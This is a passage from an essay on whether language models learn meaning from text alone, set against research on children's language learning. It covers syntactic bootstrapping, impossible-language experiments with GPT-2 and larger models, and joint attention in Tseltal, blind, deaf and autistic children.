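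Piantadosi gives an example of what models can do with such relations. If someone says that a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "it is too large", the grammar allows "it" to mean either the trophy or the suitcase. To see that it means the trophy, one has to know how fitting, containers and size are connected. Models were already resolving more than 90 percent of such ambiguities correctly before ChatGPT.

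On this view, the octopus on the cable knows more than Bender and Koller allow. If it listens long enough, it can learn that coconuts are hard and heavy, that ropes are long and hold things together, and that a catapult throws heavy things. It could then say something sensible about A's catapult design. It still couldn't pick out a coconut on a beach, but that would show only that its knowledge is incomplete, not that it has learned no meaning.

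People's knowledge is often incomplete in the same way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he still meant elms. He concluded that meaning depends partly on the trees themselves and on other speakers who can recognize them. This is a problem for the view that conceptual role is the whole of meaning. But it also suggests that a speaker can borrow a word's referent from a community, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models might do so too. It is hard to say whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, since Putnam, unlike a model trained only on text, could have gone to look at an elm with someone who recognized it.

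### Text as a record of people communicating

Bender and Koller describe text as form, but people produced that form to tell each other things, and their intentions affected which words they chose. A writer who introduces "a sponge" in one sentence will usually call it "the sponge" in the next, because the reader now knows which sponge it is. A network that predicts "a" and "the" well has to track something like common ground. Transcripts and novels also record how people clear up misunderstandings, as when a character brings the wrong cup and hears "No, the blue one".

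People who attended to things together left traces of that shared attention in what they wrote, and a model can learn from those traces without having been present. This is the best reason to expect text to teach a learner about communication as well as grammar.

How much can it recover? Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, agree that speakers' intentions lie behind the statistics of text, but prove a limit on what anyone can infer from an utterance by itself. If *M* is the meaning the speaker intends, *U* the utterance and *C* the context, then

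H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once we know the utterance. Some of this uncertainty would remain even if we also knew the context, and the last term is the part that knowing the context would remove.

Suppose a father at the sink says "Sponge!" equally often to mean "pass me the sponge", "put the sponge away", "there's the sponge" and "don't step on the sponge". The word alone leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to choose among four meanings. If the context always makes clear which one he means, it supplies both bits. By Cheng and Cotterell's theorem, a system that has only the word can be right at most 25 percent of the time, however much text it has read.

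The proof is sound, but it also applies to people. Anyone who found "Sponge!" on a scrap of paper would have the same problem. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model can read that. In practice, then, the problem depends on how much of the context people write down. A novelist has to describe the kitchen because the reader isn't in it, but a father talking to a two-year-old leaves out whatever they can both see. Transcripts of speech to young children are therefore missing much of the information the child had.

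### What children learn from sentences alone

Children can sometimes learn about a word from the sentence around it, without seeing what the word refers to. The psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed in 1990 that they rely on this especially for verbs. When a mother says "Let's see if Granny's home!" and picks up the phone, nothing in the room shows what "see" means. But "if Granny's home" expresses something that can be true or false, and verbs that combine with such clauses tend to be about knowing, thinking or finding out. Gleitman called this way of learning syntactic bootstrapping.

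In 2009, Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher tested whether children can learn about a verb from sentences alone. Two-year-olds watched two people talking. Some heard an invented verb with an object, as in "Jane blicked the baby!", and others heard it without one, as in "Jane blicked!" Neither group saw the action. Later the children heard "Find blicking!" while two videos played side by side, one of a person acting on someone else and one of a person acting alone. Those who had heard the verb with an object looked longer at the video with two people, even when the test took place on a different day. They had learned something about the verb from overhearing it and remembered it.

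Such a sentence narrows down the verb's meaning but doesn't determine it. "Jane blicked the baby" could mean that Jane tickled, washed or lifted the baby, and the child has to see or hear more to find out which.

An experiment with adults shows how much sentences can add. Jane Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1999) asked people to guess which word mothers had said in muted videos. After six clips for each word, they identified 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs. Other participants, who saw only the sentence structures in which the verbs had occurred and no video, identified 51.7 percent of the verbs. Verbs like "see" and "want", among the hardest to guess from the videos, were the easiest to guess from the sentence structures.

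Gillette and colleagues nevertheless think that children have to start by observing the world. A child needs some nouns before she can notice that a sentence has two of them, and she learns those nouns by connecting them with things. Syntactic bootstrapping is thus good evidence that children can use language to learn more language, but a model trained only on text can't start by connecting words with things it observes.

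### The same effect in language models

It is not possible to raise children on scrambled sentences to find out what they miss, but researchers can do this to a network. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, used about 10 million tokens of speech to children (this is the linguist Robert Frank, not Michael Frank). They made altered copies of the text that removed either word order or the words that usually go with a verb:

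| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Other words replaced | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Word order scrambled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

They trained two kinds of small network on each version, five times each. The RoBERTa networks had to fill in a missing verb in 109,984 sentences, using the words on both sides of it. The GPT-2 networks had to give a real sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the wrong verb, such as "push" instead of "want" in "if you don't want a new mother you better be good".

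Both kinds of network did best after training on the original text and worst after training on scrambled sentences. Scrambling also hurt performance more on verbs like "think" and "want" than on verbs like "push" and "eat". In GPT-2, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for the mental verbs and 5 for the physical ones. For nouns, however, replacing the accompanying words hurt performance more than scrambling their order.

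The comparison with nouns matters because all the networks were tested on ordinary sentences, which were unlike anything in the training data of those trained only on scrambled ones. If that mismatch fully explained the effect of scrambling on verbs, scrambling should have been the most harmful change for nouns too. Contrary to one of Zhu and colleagues' predictions, networks did not learn verbs any better when the scrambling kept noun phrases such as "your supper" together. The researchers had expected a benefit because the number of noun phrases is a clue to a verb's meaning.

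The networks therefore depend on the same kind of information as people do. But the tests measured only whether the networks could identify which verb fits in a sentence. Unlike Yuan and Fisher's two-year-olds, who could use what they had heard to choose between two events, Zhu and colleagues' networks were given no events. Zhu and colleagues also say that their results don't show whether networks and people use the same learning mechanism.

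### The nativist objection

Some of the strongest critics of language models are nativists, who have little interest in joint attention. They think children are born with biases specific to grammar, which Chomsky calls Universal Grammar. They agree with Tomasello that models learn differently from children, but they attribute the difference to the lack of an inborn grammar rather than the lack of social interaction. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues write in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that infants can build sentence structures in their minds even without relevant input.

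Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull turned this into a testable objection in a 2023 newspaper essay, saying that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks the rules Universal Grammar is supposed to impose, for example by putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. If a network would have learned such a language as easily as English, its success with English doesn't explain why children learn the languages they do.

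The essay cited one experiment, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020, on an older type of network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran a broader test in *Mission* (2024). They altered a collection of English text in several ways and trained a new GPT-2 from scratch on each version. For some versions, they scrambled each sentence at random. For others, they used one fixed scrambling for all sentences of the same length, reversed the word order, or moved verb endings. Moving the verb ending changed "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" to "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb.

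Kallini and colleagues compared the networks by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. GPT-2's perplexity was higher on every altered version than on its unaltered counterpart. Random scrambling raised it the most, while reversal and displaced endings raised it only slightly. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is biased toward languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. This bias would suit human languages but would not be specific to grammar.

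In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) interpret the same results as support for Chomsky. They point out that any learner would struggle with random scrambling, which leaves no word order to learn, or with a different fixed scrambling for each sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. They emphasize that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as well as English.

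### Later tests of impossible languages

The preference for real languages has been inconsistent across studies. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and nearly always found the real language easier than its altered versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens made no significant difference. But some real languages were harder than altered versions of others. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons in nine languages, and the real language came out ahead in only 28, about what one would expect by chance. They used a different tokenizer and training schedule, and concede that such choices could affect the outcome. *Large Language Models and Impossible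 Language Acquisition* (2026), which used yet another dataset, again found that GPT-2 did much better on natural language, with about half the error it made on either of two impossible languages.

All these studies used a small model from 2019. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tried larger ones. The table gives the increase in perplexity compared with unaltered English:

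| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scrambling | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scrambling by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The largest model learned the late verb endings almost as easily as the normal ones, which seems to support Chomsky. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the models' size. But the smallest Qwen model had a smaller gap between the two kinds of ending than the Llama model, which has six times as many parameters, so size can't be the only reason. The Llama and Qwen models had also been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were given any impossible language. That makes them more like an English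 speaker learning to read English backwards than like someone learning backwards English as a first language.

It is also uncertain whether people would pass the test. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Nativists emphasize that, in the same study, the two versions engaged different parts of the brain. Evelina Leivada and colleagues complain in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that linguists have no solid theory of which grammars are impossible, so the two sides lack an agreed standard. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Potts suggest using the models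 to look for the biases that favor human languages. Researchers could, for instance, limit a model's almost perfect memory for earlier words and see whether its biases become more like those of humans.

The tests don't help settle the dispute between nativists and Tomasello, because a network that has never shared attention with anyone could still do best on exactly the languages that children can learn.

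### Why usage-based linguists claim the success

Usage-based linguists such as Tomasello think people build up grammar from the language they hear and use, and many of them see language models as evidence for this view. The models descend partly from work by linguists such as Zellig Harris, who in the 1950s studied the structure of language by looking at which words and sounds occur together. Critics long said this approach could never handle sentences with parts nested inside other parts, but the models handle them. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that a researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could now fairly claim to have been right. A follower of Chomsky couldn't, because nobody built the models on Chomsky's theory.

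Futrell and Mahowald add that the models may have learned the structures that Chomsky's followers describe, which would be a striking success for those linguists. Children may also have inborn biases, even ones specific to language. Judging by the models, though, these biases could be mild preferences for some grammars over others, without ruling any out. Nativists answer that inborn grammar would explain why children need so little data. But building grammatical structure into networks has so far only somewhat reduced the data the networks need, and Bowers and Mitchell, who favor the nativist explanation, acknowledge that a recent attempt of this kind didn't help much.

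Tomasello's theory says that children find patterns in language and also work out what speakers intend. The models' success is impressive evidence for the power of pattern-finding, which he thought networks relied on too heavily. It doesn't directly support the other half of his theory, because the models learned grammar without having to work out the intentions of a speaker in front of them.

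## Can children learn language with little joint attention?

Language models have learned grammar without joint attention, but that doesn't show whether a child could. Researchers can't raise children without company to find out, but they can remove part of the usual social setting for a few hours in a laboratory, or study children who grow up without, for example, sight, hearing or adults who talk to them.

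Showing that joint attention is necessary for learning words takes different evidence from showing that it helps. A single well-documented child who learned words without it would refute the claim that it is necessary. If it only helps, children who have more of it should learn sooner or more easily, other things being equal, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute that. Correlations between joint attention and vocabulary support only the claim that it helps. Children may also need some joint attention but not much, in which case a child with very little could learn to talk as well as one with ten times more.

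### Learning from a screen

Young infants can hear differences between the speech sounds of many languages. Between 6 and 12 months, they get worse at hearing the differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-old Americans from English-speaking homes. Mandarin speakers read to the infants and played with them for 12 sessions of 25 minutes, calling them by name and often making eye contact. A comparison group had similar sessions in English.

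Afterwards the researchers played one Mandarin consonant over and over, and sometimes switched to a similar one that English lacks. Infants who turned their heads at the switch saw a toy, such as a bear beating a drum. Those who had heard Mandarin were right 65.7 percent of the time, about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan did. The English group was right 56.7 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

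Another 28 infants were given a DVD of the same speakers with the same books and toys. Some watched it and others only heard the sound. Neither group did reliably better than the infants who had heard only English, although both groups heard about 50 percent more Mandarin syllables than the infants with a live speaker.

A person in the room can respond to an infant and look at a toy with her, which a recording can't do. But the infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Smith and Yu could therefore say that the infants learned less because they looked and listened less. However, the infants who watched the video were much more attentive than those who only heard the sound, yet learned no more, which counts somewhat against this explanation. With 10 to 15 infants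 in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference. It also tested only whether infants could tell sounds apart, which they can do without knowing what any word refers to.

Infants of this age do learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes one study in which infants became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which infants became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home.

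Later experiments have looked for what the live speaker adds. In 2015, Barbara Conboy, Kuhl and colleagues reported that among infants who had sessions in Spanish, those who more often looked back and forth between the speaker and the toys showed more learning in their brain responses to Spanish sounds, as one would expect if joint attention helps. But in 2018, Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl found that the company of another infant helped too. Nine-month-olds started Mandarin videos by touching a screen, and those who did this beside another infant showed more mature brain responses to Mandarin sounds than those who did it alone. The other infant couldn't speak Mandarin or explain what the speaker meant, so perhaps having company made the infants more alert.

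The clearest result on word learning comes from a 2014 study in which Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff taught two-year-olds new verbs in person, by video call, or with a recording of an adult's call to another child. The children learned in person and by video call, but not from the recording. Both video groups looked at a screen, so the screen can't have been the obstacle. The adult on the call responded to what the child did, and this seems to have been enough for the child to learn, even though it is hard to tell on a video call exactly what the other person is looking at.

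These experiments lasted hours at most, but in 1981 Jacqueline Sachs and colleagues described a hearing boy, Jim, who had gone years without much English conversation. His parents were deaf and signed little to him, so he heard English mainly on television and sometimes from other children. When he was nearly four, he knew plenty of English words but combined them strangely, as in "Off my mittens". Within months of starting regular conversations with an adult, he was using much more ordinary sentences. His younger brother, who had Jim to talk to, didn't have the same difficulty.

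*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites this case as evidence that children can't acquire a language from television. That goes too far, because Jim had learned words, some of them probably from television. His main difficulty was with grammar, whereas language models trained only on text are better at grammar than at words.

### Learning from other people's conversations

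Adults talking to each other aren't responding to a child who overhears them, but they often talk about things she can see. In 2001, Nameera Akhtar, Jennifer Jipson and Maureen Callanan introduced new words to two-year-olds, either by having an adult address them directly or by letting them overhear the adult talking to someone else. Children of about two and a half learned names for both objects and actions as well by overhearing as by being addressed. Those who had just turned two did the same for objects, but the results for actions were less clear. Later studies, including one that Tomasello co-wrote in 2012, found that 18-month-olds could also learn words by overhearing.

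The experimenters made learning fairly easy. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) point out that children in most such studies had to learn only one word. The adults usually repeated and stressed it, looked or pointed at what they meant, and gave the children little else to watch. Real conversations are much harder to follow, so better evidence comes from places where adults seldom talk to infants.

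One such place is lowland Bolivia, where the Tsimane live by farming and foraging. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues used records of what people were doing at sampled moments of the day to estimate how often anyone talked to a child. They reported in 2019 that children under four received less than one minute of one-to-one speech per daylight hour.

Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson instead recorded whole days of ordinary family life in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. Each child wore a vest with a small audio recorder. The researchers analyzed nine randomly chosen five-minute clips from each of ten children under three, according to *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages*. On average, people spoke to the child for 3.6 minutes an hour and to each other for 21. Foushee and Srinivasan say that comparable estimates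 of speech to children in the United States and Canada are at least three times as high.

The Tseltal children still babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages. But these milestones are coarse, so a child could reach all of them on time and still know fewer words at two than other children.

These children still had some conversation. At 3.6 minutes an hour, a child awake for 12 hours a day hears about 44 minutes of speech addressed to her each day, or more than 250 hours a year, while the infants in Kuhl's study learned to hear a Mandarin contrast after five hours. Casillas and colleagues also found that speech to children came in bursts, at nearly four times the usual rate, so a few lively exchanges may teach a child more than the hourly average suggests.

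Foushee and Srinivasan therefore looked for words that Tseltal infants could learn only by overhearing. Tseltal adults greet each other loudly with terms that depend on the other person's age and sex, and nobody greets an infant this way. Until they can walk, infants spend most of the day in a sling on their mother's back, where they hear her conversations and can sometimes see over her shoulder.

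The researchers first tested 21 infants, aged 5 to 15 months, on common nouns. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of two pictures. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she had heard through headphones, such as "Where is the squash?" On average, infants spent 11 percentage points more of their time looking at a picture when their mother named it than when she named the other one, and 17 of the 21 showed this pattern. The table compares these infants with American infants in an earlier study that used the same kind of test.

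| Approximate age | Tseltal infants | American infants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 months | 4 points | 7 points |
| 10 to 13 months | 13 points | 6 points |
| 14 to 16 months | 25 points | 29 points |

There were only a few Tseltal infants at each age, and the studies used different words, so the table can't show which group knew more. But the Tseltal infants clearly knew some words, and if children learned words only from speech addressed to them, we would expect these infants to know very little.

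In the second experiment, the pictures showed adults of different ages and sexes, and the mothers said the greetings. Of the 15 infants with usable scores, 11 looked more at the right person, but the average was not statistically reliable. Another analysis, which used more of the data and compared looking before and after the greeting, found a clear effect. But it counted looking time in slices of 20 milliseconds, and an infant looking at a face in one slice will nearly always still be looking at it in the next, so this analysis probably makes the result seem more certain than it is. If the result holds up, infants can begin to understand some words that nobody has said to them. Greetings may be unusually easy, though, because they are loud and frequent and call for a reply from the person greeted.

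Overhearing may also add little to a child's vocabulary. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has found faster vocabulary growth in children who had more speech to overhear. The amount of speech addressed to children does predict vocabulary growth, even in a Yucatec Mayan village where toddlers heard 55 such utterances an hour, compared with 605 in Chicago. Perhaps nearly every child can overhear more speech than she can use, so a little more would make no difference.

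The largest study can't separate speech addressed to children from speech they overhear. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, used software to analyze day-long recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. For every 100 adult vocalizations they heard per hour, children produced 27 more of their own, according to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023). Mothers' education made no detectable difference. But the researchers measured how much speech and speech-like sound children produced, not how many words they knew, and a talkative child may also get adults to talk more. Tools for separating the two kinds of speech are still a task for future research, according to PsyPost's *Global psychology study overturns conventional wisdom on language development in children*.

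### Blind children, and deaf children who invent signs

Blind children can't follow someone's gaze or a pointing finger, yet they learn to talk. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, Bergelson says that blind adults' language skills are largely indistinguishable from those of sighted people. Many blind children are slower in the early stages. In 2024, Erin Campbell, Bergelson and a colleague compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied a great deal. They said much the same kinds of words as the sighted children.

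Blind children can share attention by touch and sound. A father can put his daughter's hand on a cup he is also holding, so that each can feel that the other has it. The way blind children understand words sometimes reflects this. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli who, at about three, raised her hands when someone told her to "look up". Sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. Kelli had learned that "look" could mean exploring with her hands. Her case is evidence that children can learn language without seeing where others are looking, but not that they can learn it without joint attention.

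Some deaf children have plenty of joint attention with their hearing parents but little access to language, because they can't hear speech and their parents don't use a sign language. Many of these children invent gestures, known as home sign, which Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied since the 1970s. They combine the gestures in consistent orders. In 1998, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander reported that the gesture sentences of four American and four Taiwanese children resembled each other more than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers.

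The children therefore didn't simply copy the order from their parents. Nativists see this order as a sign of inborn grammar, while Tomasello could say that it grew out of the children's wish to communicate with people who shared their attention. But home sign is much more limited than an established sign language. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a full sign language only after new schools began bringing many of them together in the late 1970s. So joint attention with a willing parent isn't enough for a child to develop a full language. The child also needs people who already use one, or at least a group to build one with.

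### Autistic children who learn to speak

Autism provides a harder test, because little joint attention is one of the signs that clinicians use to diagnose it. If children needed a typical amount of joint attention to learn language, few autistic children should learn to speak well. According to *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism* (Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron, 2023), 50 to 60 percent of autistic children speak little or not at all at around three. But by six or seven, about 60 to 80 percent have learned the sounds, words and grammar of their language, often roughly as well as other children or better.

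Kissine and colleagues reviewed 71 studies to compare three possibilities, which were that autistic children need joint attention throughout language learning, that they need it only to get started, or that some don't need it at all. In 28 studies, joint attention was related to language skills beyond the first stages. But half of these studies did not control for nonverbal intelligence, which could help children with both joint attention and language. And 11 of them included children with a less definite diagnosis, who may have better joint attention and better language, which would strengthen the correlation.

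The reviewers conclude that joint attention is pivotal when language first emerges, but that some autistic children may learn without relying on it. The support for the second conclusion is mixed. They counted a study as evidence that joint attention isn't necessary if it documented children who learned language despite having little joint attention, or if it merely found no correlation between joint attention and language. A small study can easily miss a real correlation. Evidence on therapy is also inconclusive. Programs that aim to improve social communication increase joint attention, but Kissine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the programs had no significant overall effect on language.

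Nitzan, Bachrach and colleagues (2026), in *Early joint attention abilities measured by the ADOS‐2 predict subsequent expressive language*, followed 99 autistic children in Israel who had no functional speech when they were diagnosed, at about two years and four months on average. Clinicians scored six kinds of behaviour, including pointing, showing and eye contact. The total could range from 0 to 12, with higher scores for greater difficulty. The researchers saw the children again one to two years later:

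| Speech at the second visit | Children | Difficulty at diagnosis | Difficulty at the second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a few echoed words | 49 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Mainly single words | 33 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Short phrases | 17 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

Children who went on to speak had somewhat better joint attention at diagnosis than those who didn't, but the groups' nonverbal ability did not differ reliably. Even the children who later used phrases had an average joint attention difficulty score of 8.7 out of 12 at age two, so serious early difficulty doesn't rule out learning to speak. But their joint attention had improved greatly by the time they were speaking, so the study doesn't show that children learned to speak while still having very little joint attention. It also doesn't show whether better joint attention helped them speak or the reverse.

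### Autistic children who learn a language from screens

Some autistic children learn words in a language that nobody around them speaks. *Early manifestations of unexpected bilingualism in minimally verbal autism* (Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron, 2026) reports interviews with the caregivers of 296 Canadian children aged two to six. Of the autistic children, 38.7 percent named letters or numbers in such a language, usually English, compared with 12 percent of typically developing children and 14.7 percent of children with other diagnoses. The caregivers said the children learned these words from videos, television and games.

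Dolan (2026) reports in *Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children* that the numbers depend on what caregivers remembered and that the researchers did not follow the children past the age of six. A child who can recite the alphabet in English also may not be able to speak English. A letter looks much the same every time and often appears alone on the screen while a voice names it, so a child can learn its name by pairing the shape with the sound. Some autistic children may nevertheless begin learning language through such pairings. In interviews for *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, parents of 14 autistic children said their child's first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word the child had read.

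*Screen language dominance* (Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt, 2026) describes Stella, an autistic girl from a Swedish-speaking family in Finland who watched screens for two or three hours a day. Between the ages of three and five she spoke only English, and used many phrases from the cartoon *Peppa Pig*. She then switched to Swedish and refused to speak English. When she was nine, speech therapists tested her in both languages. She scored 90 in English and 74 in Swedish, on scales with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The size of the gap is only approximate, because different examiners gave the two tests and each test has its own norms. But the result is remarkable because Stella had received years of speech therapy in Swedish.

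Other people did help Stella learn English, though. In a home video taken when she was three, she jumps on a trampoline and calls "Mommy is trying, come on, come on!" Her mother speaks Swedish to her. The phrases sound like Peppa Pig's, but Stella has fitted them to what she and her mother are doing. She heard English from a screen and practiced it on people who shared the situation with her. Her mother and siblings sometimes spoke English to her too, but only after she had begun using it herself. Gagnon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much social and non-social experience each contribute in such cases.

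Other children who learn from screens tend to reach a lower level. *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism* (Dumont, Belenger and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 autistic children, aged 9 to 16, who came from French-speaking homes and had learned English from screens. The nine who took an English test averaged 67, and the group averaged 74 in French. All 11 also played a game with three-word sentences made of invented words. In some sentences the first word determined the third, regardless of the second, much as "she" requires an *s* on the verb in "she often runs". These children learned the pattern faster than both other autistic children and non-autistic children.

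They may therefore be unusually good at distributional learning, which would make them the people who learn most like a language model. But they saw pictures with the words, and heard far less language than a model reads. We also can't tell whether their talent for patterns helped them learn English, or whether years of listening to English improved that talent.

Language learning with little social interaction can also stop early. *Visual recursion without recursive language?* describes an 11-year-old autistic boy from a Spanish-speaking family who doesn't point to share interest in things. He first used words at two and a half, when he read the captions on picture cards aloud. He scored at the level of about a four-year-old on a picture vocabulary test, and most of the words he understands name things that can be shown in a picture. When he isn't echoing others, he puts together at most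 two words, to ask for something. Since autism can affect language in several ways, his lack of joint attention may not be why his language is so limited.

### What counts as joint attention

Psychologists usually measure joint attention by filming a parent and a child with some toys. Akhtar questioned how far results from such recordings generalize. Anthropologists have described many communities outside the Western middle class where children have little joint attention of this kind, yet all of them learn to talk. Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2007), in *Joint Attention and Vocabulary Development*, add that the usual measures count only visible signs of attention, which leaves out a child who listens to her aunt without looking up. Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2008), in *On Privileging the Role of Gaze in Infant Social Cognition*, object in particular to how much weight theories give to gaze.

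Studies that film only a mother and her baby also miss what the baby does with her brothers and sisters. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, argues that theories of language learning should take account of speech from other children, who do much of the caretaking in many societies. The anthropologist Haviland (2020), in *Attention (and Joint Attention)*, compares the standard account to St Augustine's picture of a child learning what words name, which Wittgenstein criticized. The comparison is awkward for Tomasello, who takes much of his theory from Wittgenstein. It applies better to studies that reduce joint attention to looking at a toy than to his idea that children learn words from shared activities.

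Akhtar and Gernsbacher conclude that joint attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning words. They cite evidence that typically developing children, autistic children and children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can learn words without it. Children with Down syndrome can have joint attention but learn fewer words than it would lead one to expect. This does not contradict Tomasello, who thinks that children also need to find patterns. Children with Down syndrome also often have trouble with hearing and memory, which may limit their word learning.

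Defenders of joint attention reply that critics define it too narrowly. The blog post *Is diminished Joint Attention really not a problem for word learning* makes this objection to Akhtar and Gernsbacher. The objection works well for touch, since a father and his blind daughter who hold the same cup meet the usual definition.

A child who overhears a conversation, by contrast, observes other people's joint attention without taking part in it. A Tseltal baby may watch over her mother's shoulder as her mother greets a neighbor, and neither adult needs to know that she is watching. Tomasello can still say that she learns the greeting by working out what one adult means to the other. But on that account she needs to understand communicative intentions, and taking part in joint attention is only one way to get the chance to use that understanding.

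Stella watching Peppa Pig isn't joint attention, because Peppa isn't aware of her. If watching a cartoon counted, almost every child who hears speech would have joint attention. The claim that children need it would then mean little more than that they need to notice people talking about things, which Smith and Yu could accept. The claim also becomes impossible to test if someone argues that a child must have shared attention because she learned the word.

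To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as joint attention and record it separately from what the child learns. For a blind child, the list might include pushing a toy against her father's hand and waiting for him to take it. If she learned words without ever doing anything on the list, that would be evidence against the claim. Few studies come close to such a test, because they record a child's joint attention for a few minutes in a clinic and provide little information about the rest of her day.

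### First words, vocabulary, grammar and conversation

The case that children need some joint attention to say their first words is fairly strong. In the autism studies, it matters most when children are beginning to speak. Kissine (2021), in *Facing the complexity of language in autism*, considers it plausible that joint attention triggers language learning and then becomes less important. The Tseltal greetings suggest that infants can come to understand a few words without it. But all the children described here had at least some chance to share attention with someone, so none of them shows that a child could start to speak without any joint attention. The evidence is consistent with a small amount being enough.

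Joint attention probably helps a child build a large vocabulary, but it is harder to argue that she needs it to learn each word. Once she knows some words and sentence patterns, she can learn more words from the sentences they appear in, and by about 18 months she can pick up words that adults say to each other. Blind children's slow start suggests that losing one way of sharing attention delays language learning, though most of them seem to catch up.

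Grammar depends on joint attention less directly than other parts of language do. Many autistic children learn it well, and home signers develop some grammatical order of their own. Jim and Stella seem to give conflicting evidence, since both learned from television, but Jim's sentences were odd and Stella became quite fluent. Jim may have watched programs that were harder to learn from, whereas Stella saw the same episodes many times. She may also have been better at finding patterns. We can't tell from two children which explanation is right, but Stella's case suggests that children can learn a good deal of grammar from speech not addressed to them.

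Conversation is where a lack of joint attention seems to matter longest. Kissine (2021) notes that autistic people can know a language while having lifelong difficulty in taking other people's perspectives, and argues that linguists should therefore separate knowledge of a language from its use in communication. This doesn't prove that missing joint attention in infancy causes the later difficulty, because both could come from the same underlying difference. Researchers on autism also disagree about nearly every aspect of how communication and language develop, as Lieven (2017) points out in *Is language development dependent on early communicative development?*

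At four, Stella spoke English to her parents, who spoke Swedish to her. Forsblom and colleagues suggest that using a language learned from screens with everyone, in every situation, may reflect a difficulty with the social side of language. Stella had speech therapy until she was eight, and much of it aimed to help her use language with other people. In a video from when she was nine, she plays an online drawing game in English with her cousin and switches to Swedish when her cousin does.

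## Does seeing what words refer to close the gap in data?

Toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing some 10 to 30 million words, while developers train language models on trillions. Frank's 2023 paper on this data gap considers three explanations, all of which could be partly right. Infants may start with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or at least with brains that evolved to acquire it quickly. Children also see, hear and touch many of the things that people talk about. And much of the language they hear comes from people who are interacting with them and often simplify what they say.

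Blind children give a rough idea of how much of the gap sight can explain. Their vocabularies are about half a year behind on average, and even at Frank's upper rate, a child hears only about six million words in that time, compared with the trillions in a model's training data. But blind children still have touch, sound and people who talk to them, so their success doesn't show what a learner can do with words alone. To study that, researchers train networks on about as many words as a child hears, then add pictures and see what changes.

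### Text in child-sized amounts

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, most entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child in a talkative home hears 10 million words in about ten months, and a child at the bottom of Frank's range takes more than eight years.

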